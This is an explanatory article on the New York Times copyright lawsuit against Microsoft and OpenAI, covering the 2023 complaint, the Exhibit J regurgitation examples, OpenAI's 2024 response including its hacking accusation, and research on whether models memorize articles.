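# The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI: the December 2023 complaint and OpenAI's response

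## The parties, their failed talks and the law behind the claims

*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* is an American copyright lawsuit over the text used to train AI chatbots. The publisher of The New York Times filed it against Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in federal court in Manhattan on 27 December 2023. The Times alleges that the two companies copied millions of its articles without permission to build the models behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and that these products now compete with it for readers. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that the law allows this kind of training.

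Novelists and the comedian Sarah Silverman had already sued OpenAI on similar grounds, but the Times was the first major American media organization to do so, as Grynbaum and Mac (2023) noted in the paper's own report. Its complaint included a 127-page attachment, Exhibit J, with a hundred examples of GPT-4 (then OpenAI's most capable model) reciting Times articles almost word for word. The Times asked for "billions of dollars" in damages and the destruction of any model or training data containing its work. OpenAI replied in January 2024 that such recitation was a "rare bug", and told the court a month later that the Times had "paid someone to hack" its products. Nearly three years after the complaint, there had been no trial. The two sides were still waiting for a ruling on their main motions on 2 November 2026, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included,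 against New York Times*.

### The parties

The Times earns money from subscriptions, advertising, licences and sales commissions. The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023) reports nearly 10.1 million subscribers, more than 3 million registered copyrighted works and a paywall dating from 2011. According to the complaint, a business pays about ten dollars to photocopy an article and several thousand to post one on a commercial website for a year. These prices help the Times show that a market for its articles exists, and harm to a market is one factor a court weighs in a copyright case.

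OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit arm in 2019, the year Microsoft first invested in it. By the end of 2023, Microsoft had invested at least $13 billion. According to The New York Times, Microsoft would receive 75% of the profits of OpenAI's main commercial subsidiary until it recovered its investment, and then hold a 49% stake. Microsoft was also OpenAI's only cloud provider. It built a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors specifically to train OpenAI's models, and it put those models into its own products, starting with Bing Chat (later renamed Copilot) in February 2023. The Times emphasized a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella: "We are below them, above them, around them." If that description is fair, Microsoft looks more like a participant in OpenAI's conduct than an outside investor.

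### The 2023 negotiations

The Times approached both companies in April 2023. By its account, it raised concerns about its intellectual property and proposed a deal with commercial terms and technical safeguards. In June its chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, said publicly that technology companies owed "fair value" for content they had already used and would use in future. By August, weeks of bargaining had grown so contentious that the newspaper's lawyers were exploring a suit, according to two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the talks cited by Allyn (2023) in *New York Times considers legal action against OpenAI as copyright tensions swirl*.

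At the same time, the Times was restricting the use of its content for AI. Its terms of service dated 3 August barred using the content for "training a machine learning or artificial intelligence (AI) system", according to TheWrap's *New York Times Moves to Block AI Training From Published Content*. That month it also blocked OpenAI's web crawler, the program that collects pages. Both steps came too late to affect the models in the complaint. GPT-4 was already on the market, and the training data for its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, ended in April. The Times's legal case does not depend on either step, though, because copyright requires permission by default, and an owner does not give permission by failing to opt out.

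Other publishers were making deals with OpenAI. The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to the company for training in July. In December, Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico and Business Insider, signed an agreement under which ChatGPT would show users summaries of its stories, with credit and links. Publishers could therefore sell at least two things, their text as training material and their current reporting for display to users. The Times and OpenAI differ over these two uses in their accounts of their own talks.

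OpenAI (2024), in a blog post of 8 January, said its discussions with the Times had appeared to be "progressing constructively" through their last communication on 19 December, eight days before the suit. It said it learned of the suit by reading The New York Times. By its account, the talks were about displaying Times reporting in ChatGPT in real time, with attribution. OpenAI said it had told the Times that the newspaper's articles, like any single source, contributed little to training. It also complained that the Times had mentioned seeing its content regurgitated but repeatedly refused to share examples.

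The complaint describes the talks more briefly and less warmly than OpenAI does, saying that the Times spent months seeking fair value for the use of its content without reaching a resolution. *OpenAI says ‘high-value partnership’ was on cards with New York Times* (Tobitt, 2024) printed a reply from Ian Crosby, the Times's lead lawyer, that did not address the talks. He responded on training instead, saying that OpenAI's blog post "concedes that OpenAI used The Times's work".

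These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Allyn's report of acrimony rests on anonymous sources and dates from August, so it cannot refute a claim about December. The two sides may also have been pricing different things. OpenAI was offering a partnership to display Times content while telling the Times that its archive was worth next to nothing as training data, but Kopit Levien had asked for payment for the archive's past use in training. One side could easily have seen progress where the other saw none. CJR's *The Times sued OpenAI. OpenAI says that isn’t the whole story* (2024) reported that some observers saw the lawsuit itself as a bargaining move.

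The failed talks matter to the case mainly because they may show that the companies had notice of the alleged infringement. The Times argues that the companies infringed wilfully, partly because it had told them that their tools copied its work. A finding of wilfulness would raise the maximum statutory damages (sums fixed by law, which an owner can claim without proving its actual loss) to $150,000 per work, or $1.5 billion for ten thousand articles.

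### How a model recites, and how it looks things up

A language model is a program that predicts which word is likely to come next in a text. To train one, engineers gather and store an enormous amount of writing. The program predicts a hidden word in a passage and compares its prediction with the original. A mathematical procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the right word slightly more probable. This process repeats billions of times. The New York Times puts the number of parameters in GPT-4 at about 1.76 trillion, though OpenAI withheld the model's size from its technical report. A second, smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, uses selected examples and human feedback to encourage some kinds of answer and discourage others. When a user asks a question, the finished model predicts one word, adds it to the text so far,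 and predicts the next.

Training does not store articles as documents, but some passages survive whole because they are repeated. When the same paragraph appears on many websites, each copy pushes the model's parameters in the same direction, until each successive word is nearly certain. Reproducing a long passage requires that near-certainty. A model that picked the right word 90% of the time would reproduce 100 words without an error in fewer than three of 100,000 attempts, while one that was right 99.9% of the time would succeed in about 90% of attempts. A long word-for-word match is therefore hard to attribute to luck. The capacity is called memorization, and the output it produces is called regurgitation.

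Both sides accept that memorization happens. OpenAI calls it "a rare failure of the learning process" that is more likely when content appears more than once in the training data. The Times goes further and argues that the model's parameters contain retrievable copies of many of the works used in training. If the Times is right, the model is itself an unlicensed copy, and the companies make new copies whenever they duplicate it, even after training has ended.

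Retrieval, unlike training, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The software searches the web for pages relevant to a question and gives their text to the model along with the question, and the model writes an answer from both. Bing Chat did this, and so did Browse with Bing, a ChatGPT feature introduced in May 2023. In one example from the complaint, Browse with Bing reproduced the first two paragraphs of a Times article about a woman whom a man had shoved into a subway train. The article appeared in late May 2023, after the training data ended, so the model cannot have memorized it and the feature had to fetch it from the web.

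Retrieval and memorization also need different fixes. A company can stop retrieval by switching off the feature that does it, as OpenAI did in July 2023 when it found that the feature could reproduce live content in ways it had not intended. A memorized article stays in the model's parameters until someone retrains the model, and until then a filter can only try to block it from the output. The legal arguments have followed this distinction. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) treats training and browsing as two technologies and defends them separately.

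### The legal terms

Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to copy, distribute and display a work and to make new versions of it. Anyone who does one of these things without permission or a legal defence commits direct infringement. The Times's clearest example is OpenAI copying articles from the newspaper's website into a training dataset.

A company can also be liable for someone else's infringement. Vicarious infringement applies to anyone who could control another's infringement and profited from it. The Times makes this claim against Microsoft, which it says ran the computers on which OpenAI trained its models, then sold products built on the results. Contributory infringement means knowingly helping or inducing another to infringe. If a ChatGPT user asks for an article and receives a copy, the law may treat the user as the infringer. In that case, the Times argued in 2023, the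 companies that built and trained the system contributed to the infringement. The Supreme Court changed the test for contributory infringement in 2026. Both kinds of liability require a direct infringement, so both claims fail if the training and the outputs are lawful.

Two of the Times's seven claims concern its name and labels more than its prose. Copyright management information is the identifying data attached to a work, such as its title, byline and copyright notice. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 restricts its removal, but only where the remover knew, or had reason to know, that this would help or hide infringement. The Times objects to acts such as stripping the copyright notice from an article when adding it to a dataset. Trademark dilution is harm to the distinctiveness or reputation of a famous mark. The Times's concern here is false attribution, as when a GPT model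 cited a nonexistent Times article linking orange juice to non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer.

### Fair use and the stages of a lawsuit

The main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh four factors together, and no single factor is decisive.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the original. OpenAI argues that training extracts patterns of language and facts to generate new text. The Times replies that taking articles without payment to make a substitute for them is not transformative. The second factor is the nature of the work. Factual writing gets less protection than fiction, which favours OpenAI, although the Times can point to its reviews, essays and long investigations as expressive work. The third is the amount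 taken. The Times alleges that the companies copied entire articles. Copying a whole work weighs against fair use but, as CJR pointed out, does not by itself rule it out. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original. The Times says it is losing licence fees and will lose readers; OpenAI denies any such harm.

Each side has a precedent in its favor. In 2015 the federal appeals court for New York held that Google could scan millions of books into a searchable library, because the library did not substitute for the books. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, who also sold pictures to magazines, so the two works served much the same purpose. A chatbot resembles Google's library when it uses articles to answer an unrelated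 question, but it seems much closer to the Warhol portrait when it reproduces an article.

Jason Bloom, an intellectual-property lawyer quoted by CJR, thought that if a model's outputs do not infringe, nothing that came before them does either, including training. The Times argues that copying millions of articles into a dataset was already infringement, whatever the chatbot later produced. But its case on the first and fourth fair-use factors is plainly easier to make if it can show that the product gives users its articles.

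Fair use is a defence, so the companies have to establish it, usually with evidence about how people use a product and how it affects sales. That is hard to do in an early motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end some or all claims at the outset, because the judge must assume that the complaint's factual allegations are true. If the Times alleges that chatbots draw readers away, the judge must accept that when deciding the motion. Courts normally leave fair use until the parties have exchanged documents, data and testimony. Either side may then seek summary judgment, a ruling without trial, which a judge can grant only if no important fact is in real dispute.

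This case reached that stage on 4 September 2026. In its motion, OpenAI relied on an expert's search of a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations and an economist's study of visits to news websites. No court could have considered this kind of evidence in early 2024. Judge Sidney Stein would probably decide in the following months whether all or key parts of the case should go to trial in 2027, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

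## What the complaint alleged and what its exhibits showed

The Times alleged that Microsoft and OpenAI copied its articles while training the GPT models, in the parameters of the finished models, and in the answers that ChatGPT and Bing Chat gave users. Most of its evidence on training came from OpenAI's publications. It offered Exhibit J as proof of the copies inside GPT-4, and screenshots of conversations as proof of the copies in answers.

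### Copying in training

OpenAI disclosed more about its early models than its later ones, so the training evidence is strongest for GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a dataset it built from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The New York Times cites OpenAI's list of the websites in WebText, where nytimes.com ranks fifth with 333,160 entries. OpenAI later built a larger dataset, WebText2, by gathering links over a longer period. The Times relied on an open-source re-creation of WebText2, which contains 209,707 distinct Times URLs, or 1.23% of all its sources.

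GPT-3's largest dataset was Common Crawl, a nonprofit's copy of a large part of the web. The Times counted at least 16 million unique records of its content there and more than 66 million in all, so the average item appears about four times. Repetition makes memorization more likely, although OpenAI filtered Common Crawl before using it and may have removed many of the duplicates.

The Times also argued that OpenAI gave Times content extra weight, and the figures for GPT-3 partly support this. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and set the share that each dataset would supply. Common Crawl held 410 billion tokens and supplied 60% of the training text, or 180 billion tokens, so a passage in it came up 0.44 times on average. WebText2 held only 19 billion tokens, under 4% of the total, but supplied 22% of the training text. By OpenAI's figures, a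 passage in WebText2 came up about 2.9 times, roughly 6.6 times as often as one in Common Crawl. The published size and share of WebText2 imply nearer 3.5 times, which would make the gap wider. OpenAI explained that it sampled more often from the datasets it considered better.

OpenAI favoured a collection of pages that Reddit users had shared, though, and the Times was a small part of it. Times pages made up 1.23% of that dataset, which supplied 22% of GPT-3's training mix, so if they were of average length, they accounted for about 0.27% of the training text. OpenAI could fairly call that a minor contribution, as it had during the talks, but it is also some 800 million tokens from one publisher, counting repeats. The small share would not help OpenAI on the third fair-use factor if it copied each article whole.

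OpenAI had published almost nothing about the training data for GPT-4, the model at the centre of the case. The Times had to rely on outside estimates of its size and on the inference that a model which reproduces Times articles must have been trained on them. That inference is sound, but it does not establish where OpenAI got the text, since other websites also copy Times articles.

The allegations about Microsoft's role in training were less certain. The Times made several of them "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a party believes but cannot yet document. It alleged that Microsoft helped select the datasets. Alternatively, it alleged that Microsoft knew what was in them or chose not to know, and could have stopped OpenAI from using any particular work because Microsoft controlled the supercomputer.

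### How the Times made Exhibit J

For Exhibit J, The New York Times (2023) split each of a hundred articles into two parts. It gave GPT-4 the first part and compared the model's continuation with the rest of the article, printing the matching words in red. The prompts contained only article text, with no instruction to continue it.

The page on method identifies the model only as "GPT-4", without a version number. It does not state whether the Times used ChatGPT or OpenAI's paid interface for software developers, how many attempts were made per article, or what the temperature was (the setting that controls how random each word choice is). Freeman, Rippe and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs*, suspect that the Times used a temperature above zero or a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text) without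 disclosing it in the exhibit.

The prompts, which the Times describes as short snippets, vary widely in length. One is seven words from a 2020 article about the facial-recognition company Clearview AI: "Until recently, Hoan Ton-That's greatest hits included". GPT-4 replied with more than 300 words, and the opening sentences match the article exactly. Another prompt is 21 words from a story about Russian bounties on American troops in Afghanistan. The continuation is about 180 words long and differs from the original only in omitting one "that".

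The example that the Times put first in the body of its complaint needed far more prompting. It comes from a Pulitzer Prize-winning 2019 investigation into reckless lending to New York taxi drivers who were buying medallions, the permits that let them own a cab. According to the complaint, GPT-4 would recite large portions of the investigation with "minimal prompting". The prompt in Exhibit J, however, is about 300 words long and stops in the middle of a sentence. GPT-4 finished the sentence and went on for about 235 words.

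The match is still very close. All but about four of GPT-4's words appear in the article in the same order, and the longest unbroken run is around 60 words. GPT-4 wrote "key initiatives" where the reporter had written "priorities", and dropped the word "signature" from a phrase about the city's yellow cabs. It also skipped, without marking the gap, a sentence about Mayor Bill de Blasio and a whole paragraph on the $855 million the city had made from medallions. In another example, about "murder hornets" in Washington State, GPT-4 followed the article closely for several paragraphs, then moved to a meeting of scientists in Olympia at a point where the article describes a man finding a dead hornet on his porch.

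This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had memorized long passages of these articles. It does not show how often that happens, because the Times did not report how many articles it tried or how it chose them. Many of the hundred are prominent stories from 2020 and early 2021 about the pandemic or Donald Trump. Other websites probably quoted such stories more than most, which would make them easier to memorize.

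Exhibit J is also weak evidence that the Times was losing readers. A person would already need the first 300 words of the taxi story to get the rest this way. *How did the New York Times figure out the glitch in GPT-4*, published on ChatGPT Is Eating the World the day after the filing, pointed out that people usually give a chatbot an instruction, and said its writer would never have thought to paste in the opening of an article and wait for the rest.

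### What ChatGPT and Bing Chat gave to users

The conversations in the body of the complaint look more like something a reader might try. In one, a user tells ChatGPT that a paywall is blocking "Snow Fall", a 2012 Times feature about an avalanche, and asks for the first paragraph. The user provides the title but none of the article's text. ChatGPT supplies the opening, much of it word for word, and continues when the user asks for more.

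In the other, a user asks what the critic Pete Wells thought of a Times Square restaurant owned by the television cook Guy Fieri. ChatGPT summarizes Wells's famously savage review and, on request, quotes its opening paragraphs. The user then asks several times for the next sentence. ChatGPT supplies real sentences from the review but out of order, jumping to a passage about a baked alaska near the end and later going back to one about a blue drink. A reader who didn't already know the review could not have pieced it together from these answers, but would have read a good deal of it without paying.

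The objection that Exhibit J gave the model too much text does not apply to these two conversations. But there are only two, and in both the user asked directly for the newspaper's text, so they do not show that ChatGPT recited articles to people who wanted something else.

For its retrieval examples, The New York Times chose articles too recent for the models to have memorized. Bing Chat quoted at length from an October 2023 report on what Hamas knew about Israel's army and from a September essay on swimming in Paris. ChatGPT's browsing feature gave the first two paragraphs of a piece about the Hamptons. The Times printed an ordinary Bing search result beside each answer. The search result showed much less of the article and, unlike the chatbot's answer, included a prominent link to the newspaper's site.

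The clearest threat to the Times's revenue came from answers about Wirecutter, its product-review site, which earns most of its money from commissions when readers click through to a shop and buy something. The browsing feature listed all four kitchen scales that Wirecutter recommended and explained the choices, partly in Wirecutter's own words. Bing Chat did much the same for Wirecutter's three recommended cordless vacuum cleaners. Readers who already have the recommendations and the reasons for them have little need to visit the page with the links.

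The complaint also described a different harm to the Times: answers that attributed to it things it had not published. When a user asked for the sixth paragraph of a well-known article about working at Amazon, Bing Chat made one up, including quotations from Steve Forbes's daughter that appear nowhere in the article. Asked for the 15 heart-healthy foods in another article, it gave a list that included red wine. The article contained no such list and did not mention 12 of the 15 foods. A GPT model also invented five Times headlines about Covid-19, with web addresses that did not work. GPT-4's account of Wirecutter's recommendations included two office chairs that Wirecutter had never recommended.

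### The seven counts and the relief

The Times sorted these allegations into seven legal claims, or counts.

| Claim | Defendants | Conduct alleged |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct copyright infringement | All | Copying articles into datasets, training on them, storing models that contain them, and showing them to users |
| 2. Vicarious infringement | Microsoft and six OpenAI companies | Controlling and profiting from infringement by other OpenAI companies |
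| 3. Contributory infringement | Microsoft | Helping OpenAI to infringe, mainly by supplying the supercomputer |
| 4. Contributory infringement | All | Helping users to infringe when they obtain copies of articles |
| 5. Removal of copyright management information | All | Stripping notices, titles and other identifying details from datasets and outputs |
| 6. Unfair competition by misappropriation | All | Taking a free ride on costly news-gathering and product testing |
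| 7. Trademark dilution | All | Putting the Times's name on false or inferior text |

In the first count, the Times accuses OpenAI of building the datasets and copying its work in ChatGPT's answers, and Microsoft of copying its work in Bing Chat's answers. It accuses both companies of training and storing the models.

In the third count, the Times accused Microsoft of contributing to infringement by OpenAI. The fourth count, also for contributory infringement, is a fallback in case a court treats the user as the infringer. The Times argued that the companies had tested their products so thoroughly that they knew users could obtain articles through them.

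The fifth count applies better to the datasets than to the outputs. In the "Snow Fall" and Fieri conversations, ChatGPT named the article or the critic it was quoting, so it did little to hide the source. The outputs in Exhibit J have no bylines, but they begin partway through an article, where the original would have no byline either.

The misappropriation count addresses harm that copyright may not cover. Copyright protects a writer's expression but not the underlying facts. A list of the four best kitchen scales is close to pure fact, even if Wirecutter spent months testing scales to produce it. The Times therefore argued that the companies had taken the benefit of that work and, by omitting its links, deprived it of commissions. The dilution count is based on the invented articles and recommendations, which the Times said damaged its reputation for accuracy. The Times's position was that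 users who ask what it has written should get a link to its work instead of a copy or an invented version.

The New York Times asked for a jury trial, damages, the companies' profits from the infringement, legal costs and a permanent ban on the conduct. It put the damages in the billions without giving a calculation. ChatGPT Is Eating the World calculated that, at the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work, damages would be $15 million for the hundred articles in Exhibit J and $450 billion for all 3 million of the newspaper's registered works. The larger sum is a ceiling that assumes wilful infringement of every registered work, and it was several times what OpenAI was worth. The size of the claim therefore depended much more on how many works were copied in training than on how many GPT-4 could reproduce.

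The Times's most drastic request was to destroy all GPT and other language models, and all training sets, that incorporate its works. A training set plainly contains copies of articles, but it is harder to say whether a model does.

### Is a model that memorizes an article a copy of it?

The Times argued that GPT-4's parameters contain copies of the articles it can recite. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025), a computer scientist and a law professor, think this describes the technology correctly. By their definition, a model has memorized a text if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that text from the model. American copyright law defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, including with the aid of a machine. A film saved on a computer drive at lower resolution is still a copy of the film,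 though nobody could see a picture by inspecting the drive. On this view, GPT-4 can contain a copy of the taxi story even though nobody can point to the parameters that hold it.

The economist Tyler Cowen had mocked this kind of reasoning a few days after the Times sued. He wrote that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert the length into binary code and then into English, you can find the day's lead article in it. He meant that an elaborate enough prompt can get any text out of anything. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that in the toothpick case all the information comes from the instructions for measuring. The same procedure would find any other text just as easily, whereas a model can reproduce only certain texts, which come from its training data.

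Exhibit J provides a way to check this argument. A seven-word prompt about Hoan Ton-That cannot encode the 300 or more words that followed, so the rest must have come from GPT-4. The taxi story's prompt was long, but it did not contain the 235 words of output, so those must also have come from GPT-4. These examples do not show that GPT-4 contained the whole investigation, or the millions of other Times articles on which OpenAI may have trained it. The Times believed that its hundred examples were a small fraction of what GPT-4 had memorized, but offered no measurement.

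Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on who should win. A court could agree that a model is a copy and still find it fair use, as courts have often done with copies inside a computer system that never reach a user.

In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) accept that a model holds information about its training data, but argue that extracting text from it does not prove that it holds a copy in the legal sense. Ordinary software can open a PDF without any prior information about its contents, whereas researchers who extract text from a model usually know what they are looking for and often supply part of it. They compare a model to an encrypted file whose key nobody has. The file contains all the information, but it is arguably not a copy because nobody can retrieve the work. They want courts to look for infringement in a model's output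 rather than its internal workings. They note that a German court took the opposite view in a case that the music-rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI.

Their objection has some force against the taxi example, where the Times supplied 300 words of the article. It is much less persuasive for the Clearview article or "Snow Fall", where the prompt was only a title or half a sentence that anyone could have had.

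Haviv and colleagues also stress the user's role. In an earlier case about a cable company's remote video recorders, a court held that the subscriber who pressed the button, not the company, had made the recording. That could help OpenAI with the copies in ChatGPT's answers, and the Times's fourth count guards against that possibility. The argument seems to me a poor fit for any copy inside the model, which would exist before a user typed anything because OpenAI chose to train the model.

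The two groups of scholars are closer in their views of the outputs than their papers' titles suggest. Haviv and colleagues observe that news articles get only "thin" protection because they are largely factual. Thin protection still covers word-for-word copying, and nearly all of the text that the Times printed in red in Exhibit J is copied word for word.

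## How OpenAI answered in January and February 2024

OpenAI first responded to the Times at length in a blog post on 8 January 2024. Seven weeks later, it filed a court motion in which it challenged four of the seven claims and accused the newspaper of hacking.

### The blog post

OpenAI began with its work for publishers. It wrote that it had met dozens of news organizations and hoped to help reporters with slow jobs, such as translating stories and reading public records. It also wanted to train its models on historical material that is not public, and to show current reporting in ChatGPT with credit. None of this answers the charge of copying without permission. The plan to train on historical material even helps the Times a little, because OpenAI was looking for more archives while writing in the same post that no single source mattered much to what its models learned.

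Second, OpenAI argued that training on public web pages is fair use under "long-standing and widely accepted precedents". The precedents it later named to the court concerned home video recorders, image search, book search and software interfaces. In each, judges had allowed copying for a new technical purpose, but none involved a program that generates prose. OpenAI also listed places whose laws permit such training, including the European Union and Japan. Those laws do not bind an American judge, and a sceptic could reply that legislatures there had to pass them before the training was allowed. OpenAI described its opt-out for publishers as good citizenship rather than a legal duty.

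The Times's lawyer, Ian Crosby, was right that OpenAI conceded in its post that it had used the newspaper's work, since it defended the training without denying that Times articles were in the data. The concession did little to weaken its defense, because a company that relies on fair use normally admits the copying and argues that the law allows it.

Third, OpenAI called regurgitation a "rare bug" that it was working to "drive to zero". "Rare" could mean that a model memorizes little of its training text, or that memorized text seldom appears in conversations. OpenAI gave no figure for either. Models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data, so they would probably memorize more of a widely copied newspaper than of the average source.

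Under its last heading, that the Times was "not telling the full story", OpenAI gave its version of the failed talks and questioned the evidence. It wrote that the articles the model had reproduced were years old and available on many other sites, and that the prompts often included long excerpts. In January it suspected that the Times had either told the model to regurgitate or picked the best results from many attempts. In February it gave the court a rough number of attempts.

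### The hacking accusation

In its memorandum of 26 February, OpenAI (2024) told the court that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said this unnamed "hired gun" had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to produce Exhibit J, and had used "deceptive prompts" that exploited a bug and broke the company's terms of use.

OpenAI used the word "hack" for prompts that, by its own account, the Times had sent through the interface OpenAI offers to software developers. The Times used those prompts to make Exhibit J. Insurance Journal noted in *OpenAI Says New York Times 'Hacked' ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) that OpenAI did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law. The closest it came was a footnote quoting the Times's ethics handbook, which forbids staff to commit illegal acts, but OpenAI named no such act. It did cite its own rule that customers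 may not use its products to infringe other people's rights or to extract data.

OpenAI's other criticisms were stronger. Besides objecting to the undisclosed settings behind Exhibit J, it pointed out that ChatGPT had supplied only 105 words of "Snow Fall", which runs to more than 16,000. It also accused the Times of using ellipses to rearrange ChatGPT's scattered quotations in the complaint so that they seemed to follow one another. And it noted that the browsing feature's copy of the subway article began with the dateline "NEW YORK", which was missing from the Times's website but appeared on other sites that carried the story for free. If the feature took the text from one of those sites, it had not bypassed the Times's paywall, though it had still reproduced the Times's words.

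The New York Times replied on 11 March in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants' Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024), calling the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had prompted GPT-4 with "the first few words or sentences" of its own articles, which was necessary because OpenAI would not disclose its training data. That description fits the seven-word Clearview prompt but not the 300 words from the taxi investigation. The Times gave no count of its own to compare with OpenAI's.

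### The legal grounds

The motion asked Judge Stein to dismiss three claims entirely and part of a fourth.

OpenAI challenged part of the direct infringement claim as too late. A copyright owner has three years to sue, and OpenAI had built the datasets for GPT-2 and GPT-3 before 27 December 2020, three years before the complaint. The Times answered that the three years start only when the owner discovers the infringement or should have discovered it with reasonable care. The dispute was therefore about what the newspaper should have known in 2020. OpenAI's list of the leading websites in GPT-2's training data had been public since 2019. The Times replied that the research papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not mention the newspaper, and that an owner has no duty to piece together evidence from academic articles. Even if OpenAI had won this point, the claim would have survived for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

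OpenAI also challenged the claim that it contributed to infringement by users. It argued that the law requires knowledge of specific infringements, and that the only examples in the complaint were the Times's own, which the Times, as copyright owner, had obviously authorized. The Times argued that having reason to know was enough. It had warned OpenAI in April 2023, and the press had reported that people were using the browsing feature to get around paywalls. It also quoted OpenAI's statement that its researchers "work hard" on regurgitation, which implies that they knew about it. But this shows awareness of a general problem, and the parties disputed whether general awareness was enough.

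Against the claim about copyright management information, OpenAI made several arguments:

- The Times had not specified which details were missing from which articles.
- Leaving a copyright notice out of a private dataset does not help anyone to infringe.
- The outputs were excerpts, mostly from parts of articles that carry no byline or notice.
- The Times had not shown any injury from the missing details.

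The Times responded that removing the details helped OpenAI conceal its infringement. It also argued that if OpenAI had kept them in the training data, GPT-4 would have reproduced them along with the articles. That inference is weak for excerpts that begin partway through an article.

Finally, OpenAI challenged the misappropriation claim, which the Times had brought under New York law. Federal copyright law overrides state claims that protect essentially the same rights, with a narrow exception for "hot news". The exception comes from a 1918 Supreme Court case about a news service that took Associated Press stories and sold them as its own. OpenAI relied on a 2011 appeals decision against banks that had sued a website for republishing their stock recommendations. The website had credited the banks, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT likewise credited Wirecutter. The Times replied that the banks'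 recommendations were themselves news, whereas OpenAI had taken the results of Wirecutter's research and dropped the links that pay for it. Rich and Borella (2024), in *The New York Times Calls Out OpenAI on Its Motion to Dismiss*, thought the Times had the better argument at this stage but would struggle later, because a product review can still be useful months after the product's release.

OpenAI did not challenge the core of the case, the claim that training and running its newer models directly infringed copyright. It also did not challenge the vicarious infringement and trademark dilution claims. The other contributory infringement claim named only Microsoft.

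Microsoft filed its own motion on 4 March. Its *Memorandum in Support of Partial Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2024) challenged the same three claims that OpenAI wanted dismissed entirely. According to Communications Litigation Today's *Times' AI Lawsuit Reminiscent of 'Alarmism' Over VCR* (2024), Microsoft's lawyers compared the lawsuit to Hollywood's alarm over the video recorder, which the Supreme Court had refused to treat as an infringing device in 1984.

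### What the accusation could and could not do

None of OpenAI's legal grounds depended on its hacking allegation. Judge Stein had to take the complaint's allegations as true at that stage, so he could not have found that the Times had cheated. Such a finding also would not have affected whether a claim was too old or whether a copyright notice could be identified. In 2025, he let the direct and contributory infringement claims proceed, as Bloomberg Government reported in *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025).

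The same facts could matter later, on fair use. If it takes a specialist thousands of attempts to extract an old article, few readers will cancel a subscription to get their news that way, and the fourth factor, the effect on the market, would weigh more in OpenAI's favor. But Freeman and colleagues caution that courts usually ask what would happen to the market if the defendant's conduct became widespread, so OpenAI would need to show more than that regurgitation is rare today.

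The accusation could help either side on contributory infringement. As the law stood in 2024, a company that sold a product with substantial lawful uses was not presumed to intend the unlawful ones. A ban on extracting data, and filters to enforce it, would support OpenAI's claim that it did not want users to copy articles. But the Times argued that if OpenAI could count the Times's attempts, it could see what its users were doing. This argument is slightly overstated, because OpenAI may have searched its records only after the Times sued.

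### Did GPT-4 hold the articles?

The number of attempts has almost no bearing on whether GPT-4 had memorized Times articles. A model with a 50% chance of guessing each next word correctly would get 60 in a row, about the longest run in the taxi example, roughly once in a billion billion attempts. Tens of thousands of attempts would almost certainly not produce such a run by chance.

Researchers generally accept a much shorter match as proof. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) puts the usual minimum at 50 tokens, or about 37 words. He objects to a recent study in which fine-tuned models seemed to reproduce up to 90% of some books, because the study counted matches as short as five words. Prospective plaintiffs had asked him about it, hoping to cite it in court. The best examples in Exhibit J do not rely on such short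 matches.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a long match is not evidence of memorization if the prompt contained the text, but the prompts in Exhibit J did not contain the passages that GPT-4 reproduced. A hidden instruction to recite, of the kind OpenAI suspected, might have made GPT-4 more likely to reproduce them, but it could not have supplied the words.

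Extracting memorized text also normally involves many failed attempts. For many works, one successful extraction of 50 tokens may come with hundreds of failures, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). If the Times spread tens of thousands of attempts evenly over a hundred articles and tried no others, it made a few hundred attempts per article. OpenAI's figure is therefore compatible with GPT-4 having memorized the articles.

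Later work supports the Times on this question. Cooper describes a 2024 experiment in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr fine-tuned ChatGPT and extracted pieces of Times articles from it. The public never used the fine-tuned version, but the articles came from OpenAI's earlier training.

### How often would an ordinary user see one?

The evidence on this point favours OpenAI. In December 2024, Freeman and colleagues published a test of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral on three sets of Times articles: 99 from Exhibit J, 100 others that the models had probably seen in training, and, as a control, 90 that were too recent for any of the models to have seen.

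The researchers could not reproduce the matches of around 2,000 characters that the Times had reported. In their most effective test, GPT-4's longest exact match averaged about 70 characters, or roughly a dozen words, for the Exhibit J articles. It averaged 31 characters for the other older articles and 27 for the control set. GPT-4 therefore reproduced barely more of an ordinary Times article than of one it had never seen, which suggests that the hundred articles in Exhibit J were far from typical. OpenAI's models reproduced less text than those of the other three companies, and larger models generally reproduced more.

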